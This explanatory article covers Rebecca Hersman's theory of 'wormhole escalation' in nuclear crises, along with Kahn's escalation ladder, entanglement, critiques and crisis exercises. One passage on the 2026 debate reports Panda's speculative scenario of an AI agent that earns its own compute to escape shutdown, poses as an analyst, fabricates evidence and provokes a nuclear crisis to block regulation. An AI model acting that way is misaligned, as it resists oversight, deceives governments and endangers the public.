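# Wormhole Escalation and the Risk of Sudden Nuclear Crises

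## The escalation ladder and Hersman's alternative

Wormhole escalation is a theory of how a nuclear crisis might begin. Rebecca Hersman, an American specialist in nuclear policy, proposed it in 2020. She worries that two nuclear-armed states could move quickly and unintentionally from low-level hostility, such as disinformation or cyber attacks, to the brink of nuclear war, skipping the stages strategists expect in between. The name comes from physics, where a wormhole is a hypothetical shortcut between two distant regions of space-time. Hersman offered the image as a replacement for an older one, the escalation ladder.

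### Kahn's ladder and the logic of deterrence

The strategist Herman Kahn published the ladder in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. It arranges conflict in 44 rungs. A November review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) described a climb from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, across six thresholds to "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. The lowest rungs are gestures and solemn declarations. Large conventional war is rung 12, and the first nuclear use comes at rung 15, which Kahn called "barely nuclear war". The historian Lawrence Freedman, in the magazine Prospect, counted almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after that. States can move down the ladder as well as up, and Kahn drew out its upper part to counter the belief that escalation, once begun, must rush on to disaster.

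Kahn considered the line between conventional and nuclear war the most important threshold. He quoted the Pentagon official Alain Enthoven, who had called it a "firebreak", a clear dividing line that both sides can recognise and that helps to stop escalation. In a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, Kahn argued that once a war has started, no other line is as easy to define and understand.

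Deterrence theory adds another restraint, the secure second strike. A state has one if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. But that safety may lead to what is known as the stability-instability paradox. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, explains that states that feel safe from nuclear war will feel safer starting conventional wars, so smaller wars become more frequent. American strategists feared a Soviet invasion of Western Europe for this reason during the Cold War. Scholars usually trace the idea to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder, who described the logic without using the name, and Robert Jervis gave it its standard wording in 1984. In *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Michael Krepon notes that most people who cite Snyder's essay leave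 out his caveat that "one could argue precisely the opposite."

### The 2020 article

Hersman was directing the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, when she proposed the idea of wormhole escalation. From 2009 to 2015, she had been the deputy assistant secretary of defense for countering weapons of mass destruction. Her article, *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, appeared in the *Texas National Security Review* on July 9, 2020. Some references mistakenly credit it to the website War on the Rocks, which carried a podcast about it eight days later. In that podcast, *Distortions in the Fabric of Deterrence* (Hersman and Hodges, 2020), she discussed the argument with Doyle Hodges, the journal's executive editor.

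Hersman defines a wormhole as a hole that suddenly opens "in the fabric of deterrence". Competing states enter it inadvertently and then move quickly and non-linearly between the sub-conventional and strategic levels of conflict. The sub-conventional level, or gray zone, covers hostile action short of open military combat, such as disinformation, cyber attacks and the use of proxies. At the strategic level, a state's survival or its nuclear forces are at stake. This level includes more than nuclear use, so a wormhole can end in a crisis in which nobody fires a nuclear weapon.

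In remarks that October at the National Defence Academy of Latvia, Hersman (2020) listed three drivers. The first is the pursuit of asymmetric advantage in the gray zone, where a state can hurt a rival whose army it wants to avoid fighting. The second is advancing technology. The third is the diffusion of global power, which has left nine nuclear-armed states with very different arsenals and aims. She thinks the three work together, and each of the routes described below involves more than one.

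Hersman criticizes the ladder for assuming proportionate responses and a shared understanding of deterrence. This is a little unfair to Kahn, who meant the ladder as a list of options and wrote that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". In the Latvian remarks, Hersman conceded that many people had long since dismissed the false precision of the 44 rungs. She objects to the lingering expectation that a crisis will escalate in an orderly and almost predictable way.

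### Through the gray zone

According to Hersman, Russia and China have good reasons to compete below the level of open combat. American conventional superiority makes a direct fight unattractive, and digital tools let them reach an opponent's voters, institutions and leaders at home, cheaply and deniably. But rivals have no common understanding of how serious such acts are. In *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, an essay Hersman cites, Fitzsimmons (2017) asked whether a Russian cyber attack on the American power grid would be more or less escalatory than missile strikes on bases in Europe. The missile strikes have an obvious place on Kahn's ladder, but the two sides would not agree on where to put the grid attack.

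Hersman describes four ways disinformation might open a wormhole. In the simplest, a fake is so convincing that leaders act on it, or call for action, before anyone exposes it. Her example is from Lithuania, where American Stryker armoured vehicles collided on a road during a NATO exercise. A fabricated image then circulated that made it look as though they had killed a local child. Lithuania's defence minister called it a deliberate and coordinated attempt to turn society against its allies. Hersman reports no rash decision that resulted from the incident.

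Leaders may also see through a falsehood and still feel forced to respond, or to hold back, because their public believes it. Hersman thinks that nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which leaders authorise nuclear use and prevent unauthorised use, is especially exposed to this pressure. Most concern has been about "back-door" cyber attacks that disable the system. A "front-door" attack leaves the system working but targets public trust in the people and procedures behind it. The American system was designed during the Cold War for security, speed and secrecy. The public knows so little about how it works that the government would struggle to rebut rumours about it during a crisis. In *NC3*, a CSIS brief that grew out of a workshop at US Strategic Command, Hersman, Brewer and Claeys (2020) added that a modern nuclear crisis may run for weeks or months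 in public view. They wrote that confusion over who constitutes the genuine national command authority could then be "devastating", even if senior officials had no doubts themselves.

An adversary can achieve a similar effect by flooding the public with conflicting claims, which may paralyse the officials who have to sort true from false. After the attempted assassination of Sergei Skripal in Britain in 2018, researchers at King's College London counted 138 contradictory narratives in the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik within four weeks. Britain still rallied its allies, and Western countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats, although several EU states declined to join in. Hersman considers the case a near miss and suggests that a less vigilant government could have lost the argument.

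Finally, a campaign can recruit citizens without their knowledge. An adversary cultivates online groups before a crisis, then sets them against their own government when it needs to act. These recruits have their own motives, so the state that started the campaign may be unable to stop it. Hersman gives the example of the false stories that spread during the crisis between India and Pakistan in February 2019. Corrections are a weak remedy. She cites a study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral of Twitter rumours from 2006 to 2017, which found that falsehoods were 70 percent more likely than the truth to be retweeted. In one case, a self-described cardiologist claimed that a photograph of two child victims of a Syrian gas attack was a fake. Users retweeted the claim 12,569 times in under a week and his retraction 43 times.

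This explains how a government could lose track of the facts. Hersman's suggestion that it could then move to the brink of nuclear war is conjecture, posed as a series of questions. She asks what would happen if such manipulation achieved "political decapitation" or made leaders fear it. A government that believed an enemy was cutting it off from its own people and forces might treat the campaign as a threat to its survival and consider options it normally reserves for such threats. This would be the purest form of wormhole, because no shot would have come first. It is also the least developed part of the article. Flooding and recruitment work mostly by slowing a government down, and Hersman says little about how delay would lead to a rush to the brink.

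### Across the conventional-nuclear firebreak

The argument about the upper levels of conflict has stronger technical support. For most of the Cold War, the radars and satellites used to warn of a nuclear attack had few other uses. An enemy fighting a conventional war had no reason to strike them, because doing so would have brought no battlefield advantage and would have signaled that a nuclear attack was coming. *When Is More Actually Less?* (Hersman and Stadler, 2019) traces the change to the Gulf War, when American forces used strategic systems for conventional purposes, especially precision targeting.

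Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or command systems, and the danger is that an attack on one kind may look like an attack on the other. Much of the earlier research concerned weapons, such as China's DF-26 missile, which can carry either kind of warhead. Hersman was more interested in strategic situational awareness, meaning the ability to see what an adversary is doing, detect attacks and tell real ones from false alarms. Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites were used only to detect nuclear missile launches. Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System, also cues missile defences and gathers technical intelligence, according to *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a report by Hersman, Younis and colleagues on a two-year CSIS study that included tabletop exercises. The *NC3* brief states that nearly every asset in the American nuclear command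 system now also serves conventional operations, the exception being the equipment that controls the delivery systems.

Hersman builds on earlier analysis of the consequences by James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) uses the term "incidental attack" for a non-nuclear strike on a dual-use system that is meant to disrupt only the enemy's conventional operations but also weakens its nuclear command and control. For example, suppose that China and the United States are already fighting a conventional war in the western Pacific.

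1. China fires conventional missiles at American bases in the region. American early-warning satellites detect the launches and alert the missile defences there.
2. China disables a satellite so that more of its missiles will get through. Some Chinese experts have argued for considering such strikes, according to *Under the Nuclear Shadow*. For Beijing this is one more move in a conventional war.
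3. The same satellite watches for nuclear missiles on their way to the American homeland. Washington has now lost part of that view, and "blinding" an opponent is what a state might do just before a nuclear strike. Acton calls the mistaken inference "misinterpreted warning".
4. Washington puts its nuclear forces on higher alert, or threatens to use them. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 had already raised the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.
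5. Beijing believes that it has done nothing nuclear. It sees an American nuclear alert that it cannot explain, and has to consider whether a first strike is coming.

In *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton told Ploughshares that Russia could set off the same sequence in Europe by attacking the satellites to get its conventional missiles past European defences.

On Kahn's ladder the two sides would be at rung 12, large conventional war. The next rungs include nuclear ultimatums, the partial evacuation of cities and a spectacular show of force. Each sends the other side a signal and gives both a chance to stop. Large attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces come much later, in a group of rungs that ends at 38. In the example, the two sides interpret the same act differently. China thinks it is still on rung 12, while the United States fears an imminent attack from somewhere in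 the thirties, even though none of the warnings in between has occurred.

This is a case of inadvertent escalation, in which one side crosses a line that it considers unimportant but the other considers important. The misreading is not inevitable, because a government that knows its satellites serve two purposes has an innocent explanation available. Acton argues that this awareness could make a provocative response less likely. The example also begins in the middle of a war, so it skips fewer levels than the definition of a wormhole suggests. Hersman deliberately stretches the term here, writing that wormholes are not confined to the gray zone.

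Technology is putting more systems in this position. Acton notes that early-warning satellites are probably the best existing means of detecting the launch of long-range boost-glide weapons, so a state that fields non-nuclear versions gives its opponent's satellites a new conventional role and has a new reason to attack them. Conversely, because hypersonic and cruise missiles can evade traditional warning systems, the United States may have to rely on conventional surveillance, some of it visible or intrusive, to warn of a nuclear attack. Hersman asks whether an adversary's destruction of such a system would be a conventional act or a strategic one.

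### Through regional nuclear powers

Hersman's remaining route to sudden escalation involves smaller nuclear powers and allies. Some of these states may take risks because they expect a great power to rescue them. Hersman takes this point from Feroz Khan, who argued that deterrence in South Asia had come to depend on American intervention, and she interprets the 1999 Kargil crisis in the same way. Mediation may well end a given crisis, but the expectation of it can make the next one more likely, and the mediator may be drawn into wormhole escalation that others started.

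A nuclear guarantee can have the same effect on an ally. The political scientist Barry Posen used the term "reckless drivers" for allies that act boldly, with little regard for American interests, because the United States protects them. The United States bears most of this risk, since no other country extends a formal nuclear umbrella over many of its treaty allies. Hersman thinks the risk has grown since the Cold War. Because power is more widely spread, medium-sized partners such as India matter more to the global balance and can be more confident of American help. Their interests are also more likely to diverge from American ones.

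Small arsenals bring a different danger. A secure second strike requires forces that survive an attack and, in Hersman's view, enough territory for the state itself to survive one. She doubts that North Korea or Israel has the territory. Such a state cannot safely wait in a crisis, because its first move may be its only one. Openness about arsenals helped to steady relations between Washington and Moscow, but a small nuclear power may depend on concealment. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* gives the example of North Korea. If North Korean leaders believed that the United States could find and destroy their mobile missiles, they might see any American surveillance aircraft in their airspace as a threat to those missiles, whatever its mission, and feel pressure to use the weapons before losing them. A drone flight or a cyber intrusion could therefore start a nuclear crisis with no conventional fighting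 beforehand, which fits Hersman's definition more closely than the satellite example does.

### The new nuclear paradox

Hersman sums up these arguments as a "new nuclear paradox". She suggests that as states compete to win in the gray zone, the risk of a strategic crisis may rise even while the risk of conventional war between nuclear-armed states falls.

In the older paradox, stability at the top permits conflict lower down, and the two levels stay separate. Hersman credits this separation during the Cold War to a few rules of behaviour. The superpowers avoided attacking each other's central territory and worked through third parties where they could. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, they also kept up crisis communications and a degree of transparency. Gray-zone campaigns break the first rule every day, and their digital proxies are harder to control than the guerrillas of the Cold War.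 A CSIS study by Kathleen Hicks and colleagues, which Hersman quotes, found that success in deterring open war had increased rivals' incentive to use gray-zone tactics.

She presents the paradox only as a possibility. It fits poorly with the strongest part of her case, the satellite example, because that kind of mistake requires a conventional war and would have fewer chances to happen if such wars are becoming rarer. The paradox therefore depends on the gray-zone and regional routes, where the mechanisms are more speculative.

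### Where AI, cyber and space enter

Artificial intelligence has a secondary role in Hersman's 2020 article. It makes deepfakes, or realistic forgeries of audio and video, and helps propagandists tailor messages to particular groups, such as military communities, people who live near sensitive sites, or arms control inspectors. It also processes the mass of data from modern sensors, which may show leaders more, and sooner, but may also overwhelm them or contain planted falsehoods. The danger Hersman describes lies in what human leaders believe when they make decisions, and AI never decides on a launch in her text.

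Cyber operations appear at every level and are used to spread disinformation, steal secrets and break into command systems. They are unusually easy to misread because spying on a network and attacking it involve very similar techniques. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* points out that the basic difference is intent, which the victim cannot see. Space matters mainly because the warning and communication satellites there serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

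### A test for wormholes

Hersman's definition can be turned into a test for exercises and real crises. A case must first reach or nearly reach the strategic level. Whether it counts as a wormhole is then judged by three questions.

1. **Was the rise sudden?** Hersman sets no time limit. A fair reading is that leaders had little warning and less time to react than they had counted on.
2. **Did it skip levels?** A crisis that starts in the gray zone has to reach the top without a conventional war on the way. One that starts in a conventional war has to bypass the ultimatums, demonstrations and other signals that would normally come before nuclear danger.
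3. **Was it unintended?** Leaders sometimes raise the risk of nuclear war on purpose, to frighten an opponent into backing down. Thomas Schelling, Kahn's colleague at the Rand Corporation, called this the "threat that leaves something to chance". A jump of that kind may be very fast and may skip a good many rungs, but it is brinkmanship, and a state that chose it did not fall through a hole.

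## Objections in theory and the extension to AI

Kahn allowed for many paths up the ladder, so it is unclear how much of Hersman's theory is new. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, draws on Kahn's *On Escalation* to argue that states can skip rungs and stand on different rungs at once, as China and the United States do in the satellite example. Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* had also explained how a conventional war could unintentionally threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. Hersman's notes cite a later book by Posen but not this one.

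Hersman answers in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* that even among people who question the ladder, "the imagery has proven difficult to shake". She has some support from a commentary published by CSIS, which applies her theory to India and Pakistan but still describes Kahn's ladder as "predictable and linear". But people can keep using an image without it shaping what governments do. Hersman names no government that mishandled a crisis, or planned badly for one, because it expected escalation to be orderly.

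Her more original contribution is to place the start of the crisis inside a rival's society, often before the victim knows that a crisis exists, whereas Kahn starts with governments signalling to each other. Leaders also have less control in her account, because they skip rungs unintentionally, while Kahn's may do so by choice.

### A narrow and a broad thesis

Taken strictly, Hersman's definition means that two nuclear-armed states could go from disinformation, hacking or surveillance to the brink of nuclear war with no conventional fighting in between. This is a bold claim that older theories of escalation do not make. This reading covers the disinformation campaigns and the drone over North Korea, but not the satellite example, which is the best-supported part of her case.

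Hersman prefers a looser version, which counts any sudden and unintended jump to the strategic level, wherever it starts. This version is much easier to defend but less novel, because it is hard to distinguish from inadvertent escalation, which Posen and Acton had already described.

Hersman's regional route raises a further problem, because one state may intend a crisis that another does not. A small state may escalate deliberately so that its patron will step in, while the patron enters the crisis without having intended it. Hersman recognizes this when she writes that the United States might "get pulled through" a wormhole that it did not open. Whether the crisis counts as a wormhole therefore depends on which state's intentions one considers.

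The top of the scale is also loosely defined, since a "strategic crisis" need not involve nuclear weapons. Hersman asks what would happen if gray-zone tactics could themselves "achieve strategic-level effects". If they can, a campaign that paralyses a government has reached the strategic level before the victim responds, and the thesis becomes true almost by definition. But it would then have little bearing on nuclear war, which also requires the victim to put its nuclear forces on alert or threaten to use them. Hersman leaves that step to conjecture.

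### Kroenig's case for politics

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, disputes the starting point of most writing on new technology and nuclear risk. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), he argues that technology rarely changes what a state wants. States use it to pursue aims they already have, much as bakers and arsonists use fire for different ends. He does not cite Hersman, but he criticizes several authors she relies on, including Acton.

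Kroenig is especially critical of "use it or lose it", the idea that leaders who fear losing their nuclear weapons to an enemy attack will fire them first. He calls this a false dilemma. A state in a crisis has many options besides suffering a disarming strike and launching one, and the theory assumes that it will pick the most destructive and dangerous option. He also doubts that an even balance of power keeps the peace. According to the bargaining model of war, the leading academic theory of why wars start, rivals of similar strength find it hard to judge who would win, which makes a settlement harder to reach. Kroenig cites evidence that uneven balances are more peaceful.

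His main complaint is that the literature treats states as interchangeable "black boxes". He expects that the United States and its allies would use any technological lead to protect an international order that benefits them, while Russia and China would use one to overturn it. He cites the Cold War as a precedent, when Moscow started 13 of the 17 crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents, according to one standard dataset.

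Kroenig describes how technology could lead to nuclear war without a wormhole. New weapons give Russia or China a local advantage, or persuade its leaders that they have one. That country attacks a neighbour, and the United States comes to the neighbour's defence. One side then uses a few nuclear weapons to force the other to stop, the other replies in kind, and the exchange may not stay limited. Every step is a decision, and the steps roughly follow the order of Kahn's ladder.

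The false-dilemma objection seriously weakens Hersman's claim that small nuclear powers cannot safely wait in a crisis. A North Korean leader who feared for the country's missiles could disperse them, hide them, issue a warning or offer a concession. The objection is weaker against the satellite example, where nobody has to launch anything. A nuclear alert is one of the many options short of launching that Kroenig has in mind, and an alert is enough to produce the crisis Hersman describes. Kroenig also finds it "extremely difficult to imagine" an American attack on Russia or China, but this does little to support his objection, because a misread crisis depends on whether Russian and Chinese leaders can imagine one.

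Hersman and Kroenig agree more about politics than their titles suggest. Like Kroenig, Hersman blames rivalry among the great powers for greater risk-taking. She writes that American actions, "both real and imagined", from the "colour revolutions" in former Soviet states to the Stuxnet cyber attack, fed a belief in Moscow and Beijing that Washington wanted to shrink their influence. Their main disagreement is about American military superiority. Kroenig expects it to keep the peace, while Hersman thinks it pushed Russia and China into the gray zone. If she is right, a stronger American position could worsen the new nuclear paradox she describes.

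### Johnson's shortcuts on the ladder

James Johnson has done the most detailed work connecting these ideas to AI. His 2021 article, written while he was at the University of Aberdeen, cites Hersman in two notes, one on the idea of a new nuclear age and the other on information campaigns in the gray zone. A 2021 Atlantic Council brief on entanglement lists her article alongside work by Acton and Johnson. Johnson keeps Kahn's ladder as a useful picture of each side's options instead of adopting Hersman's wormhole metaphor, and argues that AI is adding new rungs and "potential shortcuts up (and down)". To explain how, he borrows three causes of inadvertent escalation from Posen.

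The security dilemma arises when steps that a state takes to protect itself make its rivals less secure. It is worst when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and AI often makes this harder. Software that finds mobile missile launchers could help a navy protect its ships from conventional missiles, but it could also help destroy the missiles that a rival is counting on for retaliation. The rival responds with threats or a higher alert, the first state sees these as unprovoked, and each round leaves less time to think than the last. Reliance on digital systems adds to the pressure because it gives an enemy a reason to attack a military's data sources early.

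Posen's next cause is the "fog of war", the confusion that surrounds any military operation. Johnson thinks that even with AI, the volume of information, some of it false, will push leaders back on mental shortcuts and prior beliefs. A third party could also add to the confusion on purpose, for example by spreading a false report that missiles have left their garrison. Johnson admits that the effect of such techniques in a nuclear crisis is "empirically untested". He also notes that the Twitter study Hersman cites found that automated accounts speed up both true and false news, and that falsehoods travel further because people prefer to share them. AI may therefore be a smaller part of the disinformation problem than it appears.

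The remaining cause is offensive military doctrine. In a war between the United States and China, Johnson expects American forces to attack enemy command systems. China mixes its nuclear and conventional missiles, and both countries favour using cyber weapons early. Better targeting makes such attacks more tempting, and the side under attack may conclude that its enemy has begun trying to disarm it. Whether AI can find hidden missiles matters less than whether the enemy believes it can. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they rely on outdated budget projections, and he compares this to Cold War fears of a "missile gap".

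A shortcut is therefore a sudden change in one state's judgment of what the other has done, as in the satellite example. In a downward shortcut, the state would decide that the threat is smaller than it had seemed. Johnson suggests that AI could improve China's early warning, for instance by helping it distinguish conventional from nuclear missiles, so that its leaders could dismiss a false alarm. He says much less about downward shortcuts than about upward ones, although they would matter just as much to the overall risk.

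Hersman and Johnson describe a similar danger with different metaphors, but the ladder has one practical advantage. It lets an analyst ask which rungs a crisis skipped and where the two sides might have stopped.

### The debate in 2026

Recent commentary mostly doesn't use Hersman's vocabulary, though some of it comes close to her argument. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026, Slovic and Lin (2026) warned that existing AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation spirals and burying decision-makers in information during a crisis. This is close to Hersman's account of flooding and closer still to Johnson's fog of war. Lin had sketched three hypothetical cases in the Bulletin in March, according to a newsletter reposted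 by Salisbury CND (2026), a British disarmament group: a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. The title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* emphasizes people instead. This hardly rebuts Hersman, since people make all the fateful decisions in her article too.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, goes much further in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026). He takes up an old problem in nuclear strategy, in which a third party deliberately sets off a war between two nuclear-armed states. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as a small nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. Johnson had extended the problem to AI in a separate article, with humans still giving the orders. Panda suggests that the third party could be an AI agent that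 earns the money for its own computing and so no longer depends on a developer who could shut it down.

Such an agent could cause or worsen a crisis without access to any nuclear system or any wish for a war. In one of Panda's scenarios, it poses online as an independent analyst of a country's missile programme and builds a perfect track record. During a crisis, it publishes fabricated evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base, and the rival's intelligence service believes it. In another scenario, it stirs up a crisis between two nuclear powers to distract them from trying to regulate the computing facilities it relies on. Exposure might not end the danger, because a frightened government could suspect that its adversary controls the agent.

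Panda offers all this as speculation. Neither of the two states would intend such a crisis, and it could begin well below open combat, so some versions would meet even the narrow definition of a wormhole. Yet Panda writes that the fake analyst's report moves the rival's posture "up a rung". Hersman was right that the ladder image is hard to get rid of, and it also fits here, because moving up one rung is a small escalation rather than a leap to the brink.

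Automating the launch decision itself raises a separate concern. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. They worry that a state could use automation for aggression. In their survey experiment, British members of parliament and the public considered a hypothetical scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it.

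A leader who automates a threat to frighten an opponent is practising brinkmanship, so the threat would not count as a wormhole, but it could create the conditions for one. If a false signal set off a fully automated system, the two sides could go straight to nuclear use without either government deciding to, and no one could notice the mistake.

### What to do about it

Hersman's first proposals concern preparation at home. She wants specialists in nuclear policy to work with other security experts, and a public that can recognise and resist manipulation before a crisis begins. She also wants senior leaders to practise their decisions in realistic exercises, so that they know how confusing the information is likely to be. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), published in the same journal as her article, similarly recommends institutional safeguards, training and decision-support systems that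 allow for the limits of human judgment. If Slovic and Lin are right, though, a decision-support system that uses AI could reinforce the biases it was meant to correct.

Hersman does not think that states can rely on separating nuclear systems from conventional ones to remedy entanglement. She quotes the CSIS study, which found that the two depend on each other too heavily and that governments need the shared sensors to deal with nuclear risks. A country that can detect some new missiles only with conventional surveillance would lose part of its nuclear warning by separating the two. Johnson proposes leaving the systems as they are and banning attacks on nuclear command and control. This addresses the satellite example directly, but a state at war would have to spare a satellite that is helping to shoot down its missiles.

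Hersman concedes that preparation alone will not close the wormholes, and she also wants rivals to agree on limits. She argues that talks on strategic stability should cover the information environment as well as weapons, and that arms control should be more flexible. She cites Heather Williams's proposal for asymmetric agreements, in which each side gives up something different instead of matching cuts in the same weapon. She calls a discussion of norms for information and cyber warfare "long overdue" but does not say what the norms should be. She also warns that deepfakes and harassment of inspectors could undermine any new treaty. She expected New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, to lapse in 2021. The two countries extended it for five years, but it has since expired, so her proposals now have less existing arms control to build on.

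Some more specific measures came out of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab organised for AI companies, officials and academics. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), quote Hersman's statement that escalation will be less predictable than traditional concepts suggest. Confidence-building measures are steps, often voluntary, that make states more predictable to each other. Three of the measures in the proceedings are relevant to Hersman's routes.

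- **Hotlines** could help governments to establish who, or what, was responsible for an action, which is useful when a satellite goes dark or an AI system behaves strangely. They work only if someone answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defense secretary.
- **Content provenance** attaches a record of origin to an image or recording, in some versions with cryptography, so that others can check where it came from. It might expose a forgery before leaders act on it. Simpler watermarks are easy to remove, sometimes just by compressing the image. Shoker and colleagues also note that states often value a technology because nobody can trace its use, so a state running a gray-zone campaign has every reason not to label its fakes. A government could still mark its own official messages.
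- **Joint table-top exercises**, in which rivals talk through an imagined crisis together, could show each side how the other would respond and which acts it considers serious. When trust is low, even these are hard to arrange.

Kroenig recommends nearly the opposite because he thinks the problem is what Russia and China want. If the problem were technology itself, he reasons, every state should accept limits on it. He instead advises the United States and its allies to invest more, keep their lead, and use export controls to deny military technology to both rivals. In his view, arms control should aim mainly to preserve the existing balance of power. These policies might well prevent the invasion that begins the path to nuclear war he describes, but they would do little about a misread attack on a satellite once a war had started. By Hersman's reasoning, they would also give Russia and China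 more reason to compete in the gray zone. The weakness of her programme is that it depends on the cooperation of governments that, by her own account, benefit from the tactics she wants them to limit.

The best-known diplomatic step on AI and nuclear weapons does not settle this disagreement. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is meant to keep a machine from launching a nuclear attack, which is not part of Hersman's routes to escalation. A president who believes a forged video, or who mistakes the loss of a satellite for the start of a nuclear strike, still has full control over the decision. The commitment does not cover AI in early warning, conventional targeting or propaganda, and the two leaders set up no way to verify it. The other seven nuclear-armed states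 took no part, including Russia, which makes the automated threat in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario.

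## Exercises, surveys and simulated crises

Hersman's argument about the conventional-nuclear firebreak grew out of *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study published in March 2020, four months before her article. CSIS carried out the study with the Nuclear Policy Working Group at the University of California, Berkeley, and with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Nearly 150 people, from young nuclear scholars to former senior officials, took part in its eight tabletop exercises.

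### Three pathways to escalation

Hersman and colleagues describe three ways in which surveillance technology could make a crisis worse. In one, which they call provocation, a government may take a rival's intelligence gathering for an attack or preparation for one. In another, a state that starts watching its opponent only to protect itself may discover that the opponent's missiles are exposed and decide to strike first.

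Another pathway is entanglement, which includes the satellite example and sensors that can detect more than their official task requires. When the United States deployed a missile-defence radar in South Korea to protect against North Korean missiles, China objected, apparently because the radar might also observe Chinese missile tests.

The remaining pathway is information complexity, in which leaders overwhelmed by data freeze or, as in Johnson's fog of war, fall back on what they already believed. Hersman and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated command tasks in which extra information, all of it relevant, did not improve participants' performance and reduced their trust in teammates. They also worry that officials who are sceptical of AI may dismiss a system's warning because nobody can explain how the system reached it, while enthusiasts may accept the warning without an independent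 check.

All three pathways start with governments watching each other, so they are relevant to Hersman's firebreak and regional routes. They do not cover disinformation aimed at the public, which her gray-zone route mostly depends on.

### What the players did

The eight exercises ran from February to October 2019. Five used a Taiwan scenario set in 2024, in which Chinese and Taiwanese warships have had a close encounter, American ships near Taiwan are losing satellite navigation, and several American imaging satellites have stopped sending pictures. The other three used a Korean scenario that starts much closer to war, after North Korea has attacked an island, taken 50 South Korean marines hostage and moved troops 20 kilometres into the South.

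In each exercise, a technology team proposed ways for the United States to learn more, such as drones, small satellites and cyber espionage. A policy team, playing the senior officials who advise the president, then approved or rejected each proposal.

The policy teams were far more cautious than the technology teams expected. According to Hersman and colleagues, the policy teams often gave more weight to the risk of provoking the adversary than to the information they would gain. They approved aerial drones 15 of 25 times in the Taiwan scenario and 16 of 25 times in the Korean one, always with limits on where the drones could fly. They were wary of stealth because an adversary that discovered a hidden aircraft might respond dangerously out of surprise. In the Taiwan scenario, they accepted static underwater sensors at choke points all four times. In both scenarios, they approved only a third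 of the proposals for autonomous underwater vehicles, which would have collected much more useful information but were more intrusive.

The players' behavior fits poorly with the thesis that people fall into a wormhole because they do not see the danger in time. They saw the danger early and avoided it. When they could not tell an adversary's nuclear command systems from its conventional ones, they tended to reject spying on either, even if that left them unsure of the adversary's decisions.

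Hersman and colleagues reply that caution is also dangerous, because leaders who refuse to look may be taken by surprise, which could create "new, unanticipated paths toward escalation". This is possible, but if boldness and caution both lead to escalation, it is hard to see what behaviour in an exercise would count against the theory. No exercise showed a cautious team later being taken by surprise.

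The restraint was also uneven, as players worried less about spying on nuclear command systems in the Korean scenario than in the Taiwan one. Hersman and colleagues quote one player who thought it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about North Korea's nuclear forces. Others reasoned that the North Koreans probably assumed the Americans were already targeting these systems. The policy teams approved cyber espionage all three times it came up in the Korean scenario, compared with four times out of seven in the Taiwan scenario. The players were therefore less cautious where Hersman thinks the danger is greatest, which is the best support the exercises give her.

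The exercises could not have produced a wormhole, because the players voted only on how to collect information. Both teams were American, so nobody played a Chinese or North Korean leader who might misread a drone. Discussions like these can show how officials reason before they act, but not how an opponent would respond. Hersman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the exercises to produce replicable data. Recent news also swayed the players. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, one group decided that the United States should send crewed, visible aircraft into the contested area before risking any drones.

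### Losing a drone

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked national security professionals to respond to the shooting down of an American military aircraft. The games were identical except that the aircraft had a crew in some and was a drone in others. Players showed more restraint after losing a drone, and a survey experiment with military officers supported the result. Lin-Greenberg argues that this "remote-controlled restraint" occurs because losing a machine creates less need to weaken the enemy's forces in return and makes people less angry. In October 2015, for example, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Moscow publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

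Lin-Greenberg used a separate survey of experts, published in 2023, to build a new escalation ladder on which actions ranked higher if they were more visible and involved more physical presence. By that logic, a cyber attack or a drone flight should rank below a similar act by troops or a crewed aircraft. The CSIS policy teams reasoned similarly, preferring underwater vehicles to aircraft partly because the public would be less likely to notice the loss of an underwater vehicle.

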